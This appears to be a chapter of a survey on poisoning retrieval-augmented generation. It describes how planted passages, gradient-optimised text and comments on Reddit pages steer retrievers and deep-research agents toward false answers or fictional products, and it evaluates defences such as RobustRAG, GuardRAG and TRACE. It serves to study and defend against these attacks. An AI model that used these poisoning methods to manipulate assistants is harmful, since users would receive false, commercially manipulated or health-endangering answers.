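Only a few companies could afford the full experiment, but they already sell models in several sizes and could start with a small part of it. For example, Google could have Gemini 3.8 Flash attack itself in the same scenarios where Argon attacked itself. Comparing the results would show whether the newer model is better at resisting an attacker as capable as itself.

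## How a retriever lets an attacker influence a language model

To poison a corpus, an attacker needs only a way to add or edit text in the collection that a system searches. A planted document can state the wrong deadline for returning a kettle, in the same tone as the rest of the company's manual. A capable model may notice that an instruction hidden in an email is suspicious, but it has much less evidence that the deadline is wrong.

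### Two conditions for an attack

The retriever must pick the planted text for the question, and the generator must then use it. If the text has no effect unless the retriever picks it, the chance of success is

P(effect) = P(retrieved) × P(effect given retrieved)

If a retriever picks a planted passage for 60% of the questions an attacker targets, and the generator repeats the false claim in half of those cases, the attack works on 30% of the targeted questions. Published studies report all three rates, so readers need to check which one a headline figure refers to.

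The first condition depends on similarity scores. Suppose a question has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and a genuine passage that answers it has the vector (0.8, 0.6). The passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. An attacker plants a passage with the vector (0.6, 0.8), the same as the question's. It scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and ranks above the genuine passage even if its content is false, because the score measures relevance rather than truth.

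### Passages that rank highly for many questions

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to make passages that a retriever would pick for a wide range of questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. Their attacker, who has full access to the retriever, starts with an ordinary passage and replaces one token at a time, using the gradient to find replacements that raise the passage's average score against a set of training questions. To make several passages, they grouped similar questions and made one passage for each group.

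They planted these passages in two large collections, Natural Questions (2.6 million passages) and MS MARCO (8.8 million). An attack succeeded on a new question if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. The table gives the success rates on Natural Questions.

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 planted passages | 50 planted passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
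| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

When a single passage was planted in MS MARCO, Contriever returned it for 75.2% of questions. The other retrievers were harder to attack, but every one returned at least one planted passage for half the questions or more when 500 were added to Natural Questions. Those 500 made up less than 0.02% of the collection.

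Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues explain in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) that Contriever's weakness is closely related to how it computes scores. The vectors in the example above all have a length of one, but Contriever doesn't require this. If a planted passage has the vector (2.4, 1.8), which points in the same direction as the genuine passage's vector but is three times as long, it scores 2.88 instead of 0.96. A passage with a long enough vector can outrank genuine passages even for questions it matches poorly. Many other retrievers compare only the directions of the vectors, so a longer vector doesn't raise a passage's score.

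The planted passages also worked in collections they weren't made for. Fifty passages optimised on Natural Questions succeeded against Contriever on 94.1% of questions about finance. But they almost never worked on other retrievers. The success rate was below 0.5% between similar models and zero between different families of models. The attack also failed against BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question.

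These passages mostly read as gibberish, which limits their effect on a generator. In one test, Zhong and colleagues kept a false claim about the government at the start of each passage and optimised only the rest. A single such passage reached the top 20 results for 11.7% of questions. With ten passages, at least one reached the top 20 for 59.6%. Someone reading the search results would see the claim, but a language model might not repeat it when answering an unrelated question.

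### Planting a chosen answer

In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker picks a question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook". The attacker's planted text must be retrieved for that question and must also lead the model to that answer. These two conditions can conflict, because a text that simply repeats the question will score very highly with the retriever but give the generator no answer. The attacker therefore builds each text from two parts, one that makes the whole text resemble the question and one that supports the false answer.

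In the black-box version, the attacker can't see the collection and can't query or inspect the retriever or the generator. On Natural Questions, planting five texts per targeted question among 2,681,468 genuine ones produced the false answer 97% of the time. This figure counts final answers, so it covers both conditions.

If a system retrieves only five passages for a question, an attacker who plants five texts can fill every place, leaving the generator with no genuine passage that contradicts them. But the attacker needs a new set for each question, so targeting 100 questions takes 500 texts. The attack therefore suits someone who wants to change the answers to a few valuable questions.

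Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, later reran the PoisonedRAG attack with one planted text per question and a collection of 361,000 passages, and found a much lower success rate of 48.2%. Qian had GPT-4 judge whether the output endorsed the false claim. The original test checked whether the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, which can count an answer that mentions the claim only to reject it. The generator was also different, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from each change.

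Qian's own attack takes the passage that the retriever already ranks first for the question, edits it while keeping it fluent, and adds a sentence with the false answer. The retriever ranked the edited passage in its top ten for 84.6% of questions, and the generator endorsed the false answer for 57.5%. If the passage had an effect only when retrieved, the generator endorsed the false answer in about 68% of those cases (57.5 divided by 84.6). *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also limits the attacker to one text per question and reports that its attack outperforms earlier ones.

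An attacker may want the system to give no answer. Shafran and colleagues studied "blocker" documents, which lead a generator to decline a question, for example by making it appear that the collection lacks the information. The same two conditions apply, but a refusal can be harder to recognise as an attack, since systems that aren't under attack also decline questions when they lack information.

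### Hiding a genuine document

An attacker can sometimes succeed by keeping a true document out of the retriever's results. For example, a company might want to hide a discussion thread full of complaints about its products. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, studied an attacker who can add a few words to a page, as a commenter or Wikipedia editor could, but doesn't know which retriever people will use or what they will ask.

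The attack relies on retrievers placing texts on the same topic close together. A language model first writes some questions that the document might answer. The attack then uses a stand-in model to search for ten tokens that push the document away from these questions. At the same time, it alters the questions to bring them closer to the document again, so the tokens must work against a wider range of questions. This takes about 23 seconds per document.

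They tested the attack on seven retrievers, using questions about economics, psychology, biology and robotics. For six of them, the share of relevant documents in the top 25 results fell by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points. For one of these six, based on Qwen1.5, the share fell from 35.8% to 28.5% on average. The seventh, a small Qwen3 retriever, was barely affected.

A fall of a few points is modest, and an attacker who wants to bury one particular page can't rely on it. The same retrievers often missed relevant documents before the attack. But the attack requires very little knowledge, and the same ten tokens work to some extent on different retrievers. Adding more tokens made little difference, but placing them at the start or end of a document worked better than placing them in the middle.

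Many systems pass the retriever's best candidates to a reranker, a second model that reads each candidate together with the question and improves their order. This doesn't solve the problem, because a reranker can't restore a document that the retriever left out. In tests with two combinations of retriever and reranker, the attack still lowered the quality of the results in most cases.

Promoting a document by the same method was much harder. When Li, Cao and colleagues reversed the attack to make an irrelevant economics document appear in the top 50, the success rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%. This makes sense because a document can move away from a question in many directions, but moving towards it requires something close to the right content.

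### Retrievers built on language models

The retrievers that Zhong and colleagues attacked in 2023 were based on BERT-style encoders, which are small by current standards. Many newer retrievers are built on large language models. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues repeated the white-box attack on eight retrievers, two of them older encoders, planting 10 or 50 documents in collections of millions. Each cell gives the share of new questions for which a planted document ranked in the top 20, first with 10 planted documents and then with 50.

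| Retriever | Type | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | Encoder | 78.8% / 94.8% | 49.0% / 89.3% | 94.4% / 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | Encoder | 6.3% / 21.2% | 0.6% / 6.1% | 22.7% / 55.0% |
| Qwen3 | Language model | 1.3% / 5.2% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.8% / 11.0% |
| Linq | Language model | 4.5% / 14.8% | 0.0% / 0.7% | 15.6% / 43.8% |
| GTE | Language model | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
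| ReasonIR | Language model, for reasoning | 0.8% / 3.8% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.7% |
| DIVER | Language model, for reasoning | 10.6% / 20.7% | 5.6% / 8.4% | 3.7% / 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | Language model, for reasoning | 5.4% / 11.9% | 5.4% / 10.1% | 8.7% / 24.1% |

The best of the newer retrievers are far more robust than Contriever, but being a newer type of model doesn't guarantee robustness. On MS MARCO, the encoder BGE-M3 resisted 50 planted documents better than DIVER and ReasonEmbed. Linq did well on two of the collections but badly on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The average gap in robustness between old and new retrievers is hard to estimate because the comparison included only two encoders, one of which was unusually easy to attack.

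Larger retrievers within a single model family seem to resist attack better. When Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3 retriever on HotpotQA, the attack success rate with 50 planted documents fell from 25.1% for the smallest to 11.0% for the largest. On Natural Questions, though, the middle size resisted slightly better than the largest.

GTE's perfect record is harder to interpret. As the image defences showed, a gradient attack can fail because the gradient is misleading, even when the model is vulnerable. GTE's developers haven't published the details of its training, and Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues couldn't explain its result. They retrained a small Qwen3 retriever in two ways that might have accounted for it, but neither consistently made the model more robust. An attack designed for GTE would be a better test of its robustness.

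A retriever that resists planted documents may still be sensitive to how people phrase their questions. On MS MARCO, a misspelt word lowered Contriever's ranking quality by about 42%, compared with 6 to 12% for Qwen3, Linq and GTE. But replacing a word with a synonym lowered ranking quality by 22 to 27% for every dense retriever in the study.

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues also tested attackers who don't know which retriever a system uses. They planted the documents made for each retriever in the collections searched by the others. The success rate was below 1% for every pair of retrievers and every collection, even when the target was Contriever. This confirms the 2023 study's finding with newer and more varied models. The researchers didn't test the stronger attack of training a stand-in to imitate the target, which they describe as an important open threat.

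Qian's documents, however, reached the top ten for an average of 64.7% of questions on retrievers they weren't made for, including commercial ones. His attack is very different. The documents that failed to transfer were strings of tokens meant to score highly on a wide range of questions, and they depend on the quirks of one model. Qian's are readable passages about the question itself, which a good retriever should rank highly. So better retrievers can protect a system from gibberish, but they may give little protection against a relevant passage with a false sentence in it.

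### Chunks and rerankers

Real systems also process documents more than the early experiments did. They usually split long documents into chunks before indexing them, and many then rerank the chunks they retrieve. Either step can make a planted text less likely to work. For example, an attack that depends on a whole document may fail if the false answer ends up in a different chunk from the text that triggers retrieval.

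Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured the effect of chunking and reranking by running several attacks on a system with only a retriever and a generator, then on one that included those two steps. The figures are the share of targeted questions from Natural Questions that received the attacker's answer, with GPT-4o as the generator.

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
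| --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| The attack by Nie and colleagues | 92.8% | 92.2% |

If GPT-4o was equally likely to base its answer on a planted text in both systems, then chunking and reranking let through only about one in seven of PoisonedRAG's successful attacks. That is a large improvement from steps developers add to get better answers. The comparison adds both steps together, so it doesn't show which one stopped more attacks.

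The last row gives results for an attacker who expects these steps. Nie and colleagues optimised their texts to score well with a reranker and to make sense wherever the system might cut them. Chunk size still made some difference. With chunks of 128 characters, the attack succeeded between about 70% and 86% of the time, depending on the rest of the system. Removing the part of the attack aimed at the reranker lowered the success rate from 92.2% to 55.8%.

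The attacker in this study has an important advantage because her stand-in models are of the same type as the target's. This is realistic in some cases, since many companies use openly available rerankers, but an outsider might guess the wrong type. The winning attack was also the study's own, and the older attacks were run in conditions they weren't built for.

### Deep-research agents and the pages they share

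The experiments so far all use a fixed collection, but a deep-research agent searches the live web. It breaks a question into parts, sends many queries to a search engine, and writes a long report with citations. This might seem safer, because nobody can predict the exact queries, and a false claim on one page should have to compete with dozens of other sources.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that deep-research agents' searches often return the same pages. The researchers ran 176 questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding a Mexican restaurant, and included many rewordings of the same request for each topic.

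Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from eight sites where users supply the content, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. Reddit supplied more than half of these pages. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, every agent retrieved the same user-written page for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions about comparing products.

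An attacker can exploit a retriever without knowing what anyone will ask, by finding a page that is often retrieved for a topic and posting a comment there that recommends her product. An agent researching the topic may then retrieve the page and repeat the recommendation, even if the comment contains no instructions to the model.

The results depend heavily on the choice of topics. The researchers chose subjects where community advice is common and manipulation could be profitable, so the 176 questions don't represent everything people ask. The two groups of questions about weight-loss and muscle supplements turned up hardly any recurring user-written pages, so there was almost nothing to attack.

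### What 13 added words did

The researchers tested the attack without posting anything on the real web. A program between each agent and the search engine added their text to a chosen page only when that page appeared in the results. Each text promoted something fictional, so any mention of it in a report must have come from the attack. In one example, an agent asked about Mexican food near Austin recommended a restaurant that doesn't exist and cited the altered Reddit page.

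In the main experiment, the researchers altered only the user-written page that each agent retrieved most often for the topic, adding about 13 words to the short snippet that a search engine shows for it.

| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report mentioned the fictional item, all runs | Report mentioned it, when the page was returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
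| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract says that 38 to 51% of the generated reports mentioned the fictional item, but those figures count only runs in which the search returned the altered page, as the last column shows. Over all runs, the range was 22 to 37%. The item never appeared when the search hadn't returned the page, so the formula holds exactly. For Co-STORM, it gives 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307.

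Altering three pages instead of one raised the overall rates to between 33% and 46%, mostly because the searches were more likely to return at least one of them. How often the retrieved content then appeared in the report varied a lot by topic. A fictional roadside-assistance company appeared in every STORM report for which the search returned the altered page, while a fictional investment in the cryptocurrency topic appeared in none. The researchers suggest that the generator gives less weight to claims about an unknown cryptocurrency. Some topics had only about ten runs, so the differences between them are rough estimates.

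When the team added words to a snippet, they assumed that the search engine would show the attacker's words there, but a real comment might sit far down a long thread and never appear in the snippet. They therefore also tested whole Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of three pages. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. When the search returned an altered page, Co-STORM's reports mentioned the fictional item 52.5% of the time, STORM's 40.6% and OmniThink's 29.7%. Across all runs, the rates were 18.8%, 30.7% and 18.3%, respectively.

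The simulation favours the attacker in some ways. The researchers chose their pages by watching the agents' own searches, while a real attacker might have to guess from ordinary search results. Moderators might also delete the comment before a search engine indexes it. On the other hand, the simulation placed the text at the end, and a comment near the top of a thread would probably have more influence. The agents all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports. A newer model might be less likely to repeat a recommendation that only one commenter makes, and the experiment would be easy to repeat with one.

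After an early version of the study attracted publicity, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that people were already posting material there to manipulate AI answers. Zhang and colleagues then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such communities, mostly about substances with little evidence behind them. Its search returned a page with their text for 21.5% of the questions, and 10% of all reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist. Such a report could harm a reader's health.

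It's unclear how much of this applies to commercial products. The researchers thought it would be unethical to test them by planting false text on the real web, so they only counted citations. User-written sites supplied 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of the 748 in reports from OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's agent may be much less exposed, or it may read such pages without citing them. Commercial chatbots can still be manipulated. Marketplace, an American business news programme, described a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

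### Blocking sources and filtering text

The simplest defence is to ignore sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight sites for Co-STORM and ran all 176 questions again. Blocking prevents attacks through those sites, but they say it also makes the reports worse. The measured loss was small. The average quality score, assigned by another language model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the average number of citations fell from 14.9 to 12.9.

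The researchers argue that their measures don't capture what readers would lose from blocking, such as a customer's first-hand account of trying to cancel a subscription. That is plausible, since an official page is unlikely to explain how the company makes cancelling difficult. But the claim that blocking harms quality depends more on this argument than on their data. It would be better to ask people with real problems which report helped them more. The researchers also tested blocking only on Co-STORM. It might harm OmniThink more, since OmniThink retrieves fewer pages.

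A list of eight sites also leaves many others open. For instance, the Dark Sourcery scammers posted fake support numbers on government and university websites, which a designer would be more likely to list as trusted sources.

Another defence is to inspect each piece of text before the agent uses it. One common filter measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Gibberish has high perplexity, so this filter can catch many passages generated by gradient-based methods. But the planted text in this study came from a language model and was more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments, so the filter would remove genuine comments and keep the planted ones. Filtering out unusually fluent text instead wouldn't help much, because even the best of three such measures would identify the altered snippet in a pair only about two times in three.

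A developer could instead ask a language model to judge every snippet. The researchers estimate that this would increase model calls by 7 to 11% if the agent checked only user-written pages, and by 33 to 61% if it checked everything. They also considered a smaller classifier trained for the job, but it would need labelled examples of planted text, and attackers could change their style once the classifier was in use. Any such filter also has to tell a paid recommendation from an honest one, and the two may use the same words.

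The last defence they tested looks for signs of manipulation in the finished report. They compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question and found them very similar. For Co-STORM, the average similarity was 0.86, where 1 means identical meaning, while clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged 0.72 with each other. This comparison is slightly biased against the defence, because reports on different questions would naturally differ more. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. Still, a measure of overall similarity seems unlikely to catch the attack, since the only change may be one extra recommendation in a long report. A real defender also wouldn't usually have a clean report for comparison.

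## Defences for systems that combine retrieval and generation

A developer can try to stop a planted passage at several steps before it changes an answer. The retriever can rank it lower, a filter can remove it from the results, or the generator can limit how much any one passage counts. If all of these fail, an investigator can still trace the wrong answer back to the passage that caused it.

### Keeping planted passages out of the results

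Many attacks add text to a document unrelated to a question so that the document's vector moves closer to the question's. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two defences that weaken the effect of the added text.

RAGPart relies on the fact that the vector for a fragment of a document is usually close to the vector for the whole. The system might cut each document into five fragments, compute a vector for each, and average the vectors in every possible group of three, which gives ten averaged vectors per document. It then runs one search for each grouping and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. Suppose four fragments of a planted document score 0.1 against a question, and the fifth, which contains the attacker's text, scores 0.9. Groups that include the fifth average about 0.37, and the others average 0.1. A genuine passage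 that scores 0.6 in every group ranks above the planted document in all ten searches.

RAGMask retrieves more candidate documents than it needs, hides a few words of each at a time, and measures how far each document's score falls. A sharp fall suggests that the hidden words account for most of the document's rank, so the system deletes them and ranks the candidates again.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences on four retrievers. For each question, the attacker tried to make the retriever return randomly chosen documents. The table shows results on Natural Questions for an attack in which a language model rewrites the document to bring it closer to the question. Each cell gives the figure with no defence, then with RAGPart, then with RAGMask.

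| Retriever | Found a relevant document (no attack) | Returned a planted document (under attack) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 78% / 54% / 69% | 91% / 6% / 8% |
| ANCE | 55% / 18% / 35% | 79% / 3% / 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% / 76% / 80% | 81% / 7% / 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% / 49% / 59% | 70% / 5% / 7% |

Both defences stop most of the attacks, but they reduce retrieval success on clean questions by much more than the "minimal drop" claimed in the paper. With RAGPart, ANCE finds a relevant document for only a third as many questions as it does without the defence. RAGMask does less damage, but its two columns come from different mask lengths, so they don't describe a single setting. Tuning may help. In one test on financial questions, a more lenient version of RAGMask cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 9%, while the share of clean questions with a relevant result fell only from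 74% to 71%.

The attacks in these tests targeted the retriever and were not adapted to the defence. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that beating RAGPart would require a fragment with an unusually long vector, which is hard to produce and easy to spot. That is doubtful for Contriever, which was so easy to attack partly because it is sensitive to long vectors.

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) also looks for fragile matches, but does so by comparing gradients. For each question and passage, it randomly disturbs the passage and the retriever's calculations 20 times, each time computing the gradient of the score with respect to a few of the retriever's parameters. The gradients should mostly agree if the whole passage is relevant, but vary if the score depends on a few carefully chosen tokens, because they should change whenever a disturbance removes one of those tokens. ProGRank measures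 agreement by dividing the length of the average gradient by the gradients' root-mean-square length. For a single parameter, 20 gradients of 1 give an agreement of 1, while ten gradients of 2 and ten of 0 give about 0.71. ProGRank lowers the rank of passages with low agreement.

Without a defence, attacks on three sets of questions succeeded 76% to 91% of the time on average, according to a language-model judge. With the ProGRank defence, the judge found no successful attacks. Yin and colleagues also ran attacks designed to evade ProGRank, and the average success rate stayed below 5% on every dataset.

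These are the best results of any defence at the retrieval stage, but the test was small. Each question came with only 50 clean passages, whereas a real collection might contain millions. All the attacks used optimised strings of tokens, the kind of text ProGRank is designed to detect. The system answered only 38% to 45% of the attacked questions correctly, so blocking the false answer often didn't restore the right one. On clean questions from HotpotQA, a score for overlap with the right answer fell from 0.440 to 0.304. Clean results on Natural Questions improved slightly, but varied too much to show a real gain.

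None of these methods can do much about a passage that is relevant but false. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that only a later stage can catch such an error, and give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin.

### Removing suspicious groups

When an attacker plants several texts with the same false answer, those texts tend to resemble each other more closely than genuine pages do. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this resemblance to filter retrieved passages. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-identical copies, and groups the rest by the distance between their vectors. It then gives each group of three or more passages a suspicion score, which is higher for groups that are large, tightly packed and close to the question. The generator reads all the remaining passages except those in the highest-scoring group.

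GuardRAG cut the attack success rate on HotpotQA from 77% to 6% when the attacker planted five texts per question and Llama-2-13B generated the answers. Splitting the planted texts into a group of three and a group of two didn't help the attacker. A stronger attacker, who knew about GuardRAG, wrote 15 texts and used feedback from the defence to choose the five that were least alike. This attack succeeded 23% of the time, and the system answered only 64% of questions correctly.

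Genuine pages can also resemble each other. GuardRAG answered 90% of ordinary clean questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 72% when Jiao and colleagues used retrieval results in which correct passages paraphrased one another. In that test, the filter removed an average of 3.6 passages per question, all of them genuine.

GuardRAG also never removes a group of fewer than three passages, so an attacker can avoid it by planting only one. The filter might even help her, because it can remove three genuine passages that closely agree and leave hers. Qian's attack, described earlier, produced the false answer for more than half of its target questions using only one text per question.

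### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that limits the influence of every passage instead of trying to identify planted ones. Its method is called isolate-then-aggregate.

An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so an instruction in a single planted passage can make the model ignore the rest. In its simplest form, RobustRAG instead gives the model the question with one passage at a time and collects a separate answer for each. A planted passage may completely control its own answer, but it can't affect the others. The system then combines the answers, limiting how much each one can influence the final answer.

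Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return a kettle, and the retriever finds ten passages. Eight lead the model to answer "30 days", and the other two don't mention returns, so the model abstains and the vote is 8 to 0. If an attacker replaces three of the supporting passages with ones that say "90 days", the right answer still wins, 5 to 3. If the attacker replaces four, the vote is tied at 4 to 4 and the right answer is no longer guaranteed to win.

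Each replacement takes a vote from the right answer and gives one to the wrong answer. If the right answer starts with n votes and the wrong one with w, it survives k replacements as long as n − k > w + k, or

k < (n − w)/2

Even one honest mistake in the passages makes the attack easier. If one of the eight were out of date and already contained "90 days", the vote would start at 7 to 1, and an attacker could force a tie by replacing three of the correct passages.

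The proof holds whatever the content or length of the planted passages, even if the attacker knows the question, the models and every detail of the defence. A limit on the number of planted passages also suits text much better than randomised smoothing's limit on the size of changes.

Free-text answers are harder to count than votes because "30 days" and "you have a month" mean nearly the same thing. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each answer, count each keyword at most once per answer, and ask the model to write a final answer from the common ones. An attacker gains nothing by repeating "90 days" a thousand times in one passage. In the other version, the model predicts each new word separately from each passage as it writes, and the system combines the probabilities. No probability can exceed 1, so one passage can add only a limited amount to any word's total.

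Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG mostly with one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% of questions correctly with no attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of questions, about half of those it answered correctly, they could prove that the answer would stay correct under any permitted attack. RobustRAG also cut the success rates of the attacks they tried, including PoisonedRAG, from over 90% to about 10%.

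### What the vote assumes

RobustRAG's guarantee depends on how many retrieved passages are malicious. Xiang and colleagues argue that this number is usually small in web search, because an attacker can't easily take over most of the top results. But the attacker decides how many texts to plant, and a PoisonedRAG attack can fill every place in the results. RobustRAG can't enforce the limit its proof requires.

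The vote also works only if individual passages can answer the question on their own. Suppose one passage says that kettles count as small appliances, and another says that customers can return small appliances within 60 days. A model that reads only one of them can't give the deadline for returning a kettle, so it might abstain all ten times. One planted passage that states a false deadline would then win with a single vote.

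RobustRAG can group neighbouring passages and produce one answer per group. This helps if an answer is split across two passages that happen to be in the same group, but one planted passage can then corrupt its whole group's answer. Ten passages in pairs give only five votes. Even if all five would otherwise be right, three planted passages in different pairs can outvote the other two, whereas ten separate right answers would keep their majority if four were corrupted. Pathmanathan and colleagues also object that every question requires several runs of the language model.

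### Finding passages that don't contradict each other

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that counting keywords or probabilities loses too much information. Their system also answers from each document separately, but it uses those answers only to choose which documents to keep. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the generator reads that set together. If two sets are equally large, the system picks the one with the higher-ranked documents. In the kettle example, this would break the 4 to 4 tie in favour of the side with the highest-ranked passage.

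Shen and colleagues report high accuracy on clean questions and particularly good results on long answers, where earlier methods struggled. But questions that need several passages remain a problem. If each genuine passage contains only half of the answer and the model abstains on all of them, nothing contradicts the planted passage, so it may stay in the set.

With a perfect contradiction model, ReliabilityRAG would keep exactly the genuine documents whenever the attacker controls fewer than half. With an imperfect model, the proof holds only if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the model makes few mistakes. For eight genuine documents and two planted ones, the model's rate of wrongly reporting a contradiction between two genuine answers must be below 6.25%, and this limit falls as the number of documents grows. The model that Shen and colleagues use gets about 9%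 of ordinary test cases wrong, and 30% of cases that people wrote to be difficult. Those tests cover more than contradictions, so the comparison is rough, but the system probably doesn't meet the proof's conditions. An attacker who knew the design could also word her text to make the contradiction model fail.

Jiao and colleagues compared these systems with GuardRAG on HotpotQA, using three or five planted texts among ten candidates. Both proportions exceed ReliabilityRAG's limit of one fifth. The table gives attack success rates.

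| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32% | 30% | 74% | 77% |
| RobustRAG | 30% | 33% | 33% | 62% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 16% | 46% | 18% | 48% |
| GuardRAG | 6% | 8% | 3% | 6% |

With five planted texts, GPT-4o did worse with ReliabilityRAG than with no defence, probably because the planted texts agreed with each other and formed the largest consistent set, so the generator never read the genuine ones. When GPT-4o could read all the texts, it often worked out the right answer. GuardRAG's lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because its developers ran the comparison and the attack was the kind GuardRAG handles best.

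### Tracing an attack

If a false answer gets through, the operator of the collection will want to find and delete the text responsible. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which retrieves the top passages for a question that received a wrong answer and identifies the ones responsible. It then retrieves again, until the top results contain no more planted text. Deleting the planted text protects later users but not the person who received the wrong answer.

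Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, try to do the tracing before the generator answers. Their system, TRACE, uses gradients to find the words in each passage that most push the generator to start its answer with "Yes, the answer is:". If the same words stand out in several passages, TRACE runs a second check and then raises an alarm. Those words often include the answer the attacker wanted. The method needs access to the generator's parameters, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

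Chen and colleagues tested TRACE and RAGForensics on PoisonedRAG attacks with five planted texts per question. With Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions, TRACE detected 99% of attacks and took 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 96% and 9 seconds for RAGForensics. But they had tuned TRACE to catch as many attacks as possible. In a more balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions. If one question in a thousand is under attack, TRACE would raise about 150 false alarms for every attack it detects. It also has no repetition to find if an attacker plants one text instead of five.

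False alarms became more common when genuine pages agreed. Chen and colleagues collected 17 sets of results in which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, and TRACE raised an alarm 39% of the time. The sample is small, but GuardRAG also raised false alarms on paraphrases.

### Is a highly ranked page more reliable?

Retrievers score pages for relevance, so a system needs another signal to identify reliable ones. Shen and colleagues use the search engine's ranking for this, arguing that search companies have spent more than two decades making it hard to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues disagree and assume an attacker can control a page's rank.

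Who is right depends on the retriever. A web search engine ranks pages partly by the site's reputation, which takes effort to fake. A dense retriever searching a company's files ranks them only by similarity score, which attackers optimise. Even on the web, an attacker can post on a site that already has a good reputation. In the deep-research experiments described earlier, the planted words appeared on popular Reddit pages that already ranked well. A better signal would have to cover the individual comment and its author as well as the page.

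### When many pages repeat one source

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG treat agreement between passages as a sign of truth, while GuardRAG and TRACE treat it as a sign of attack. Either can be right, depending on whether the pages got their information independently, which is often impossible to tell from the text alone.

Suppose six of the eight supporting passages about kettles were copied from one supplier's leaflet. If someone changes the leaflet and the copies follow, six votes switch at once and the wrong deadline wins 6 to 2, even though the original vote of 8 to 0 looked safe against three planted passages. Counting the copies as a single source would leave only three votes and show that the margin was thin. GuardRAG removes near-identical copies but not paraphrases. None of these defences traces where a page got its facts, and the scammers behind Dark Sourcery relied on this when they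 posted the same phone number in many places.

### Parts that work alone and fail together

A filter's score can be a poor guide to how well the whole system will resist attack. In one of Jiao and colleagues' tests, GuardRAG removed 95% of the planted texts regardless of which generator followed it. With the remaining texts, the attack still succeeded 20% of the time against the weaker generator, Llama-2-7B, compared with 2% against GPT-4o.

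Defences can also undermine each other. Voting needs many genuine passages, but RAGPart makes a retriever miss some of them. If the eight supporting passages about kettles fell to five, the vote would withstand two replacements instead of three. Placing GuardRAG before a vote could be worse, because it might filter out the majority the vote depends on. Developers therefore need to attack the combined system, with the chunking and reranking it will use in practice, as well as each part.

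### Changing collections and lost experience

Most of these tests use a fixed set of questions and a fixed collection of documents. Jiao and colleagues even set one of GuardRAG's thresholds using 300 sample questions from the same three datasets they used for testing. A company's files or the web may look different from these collections, and they change every day.

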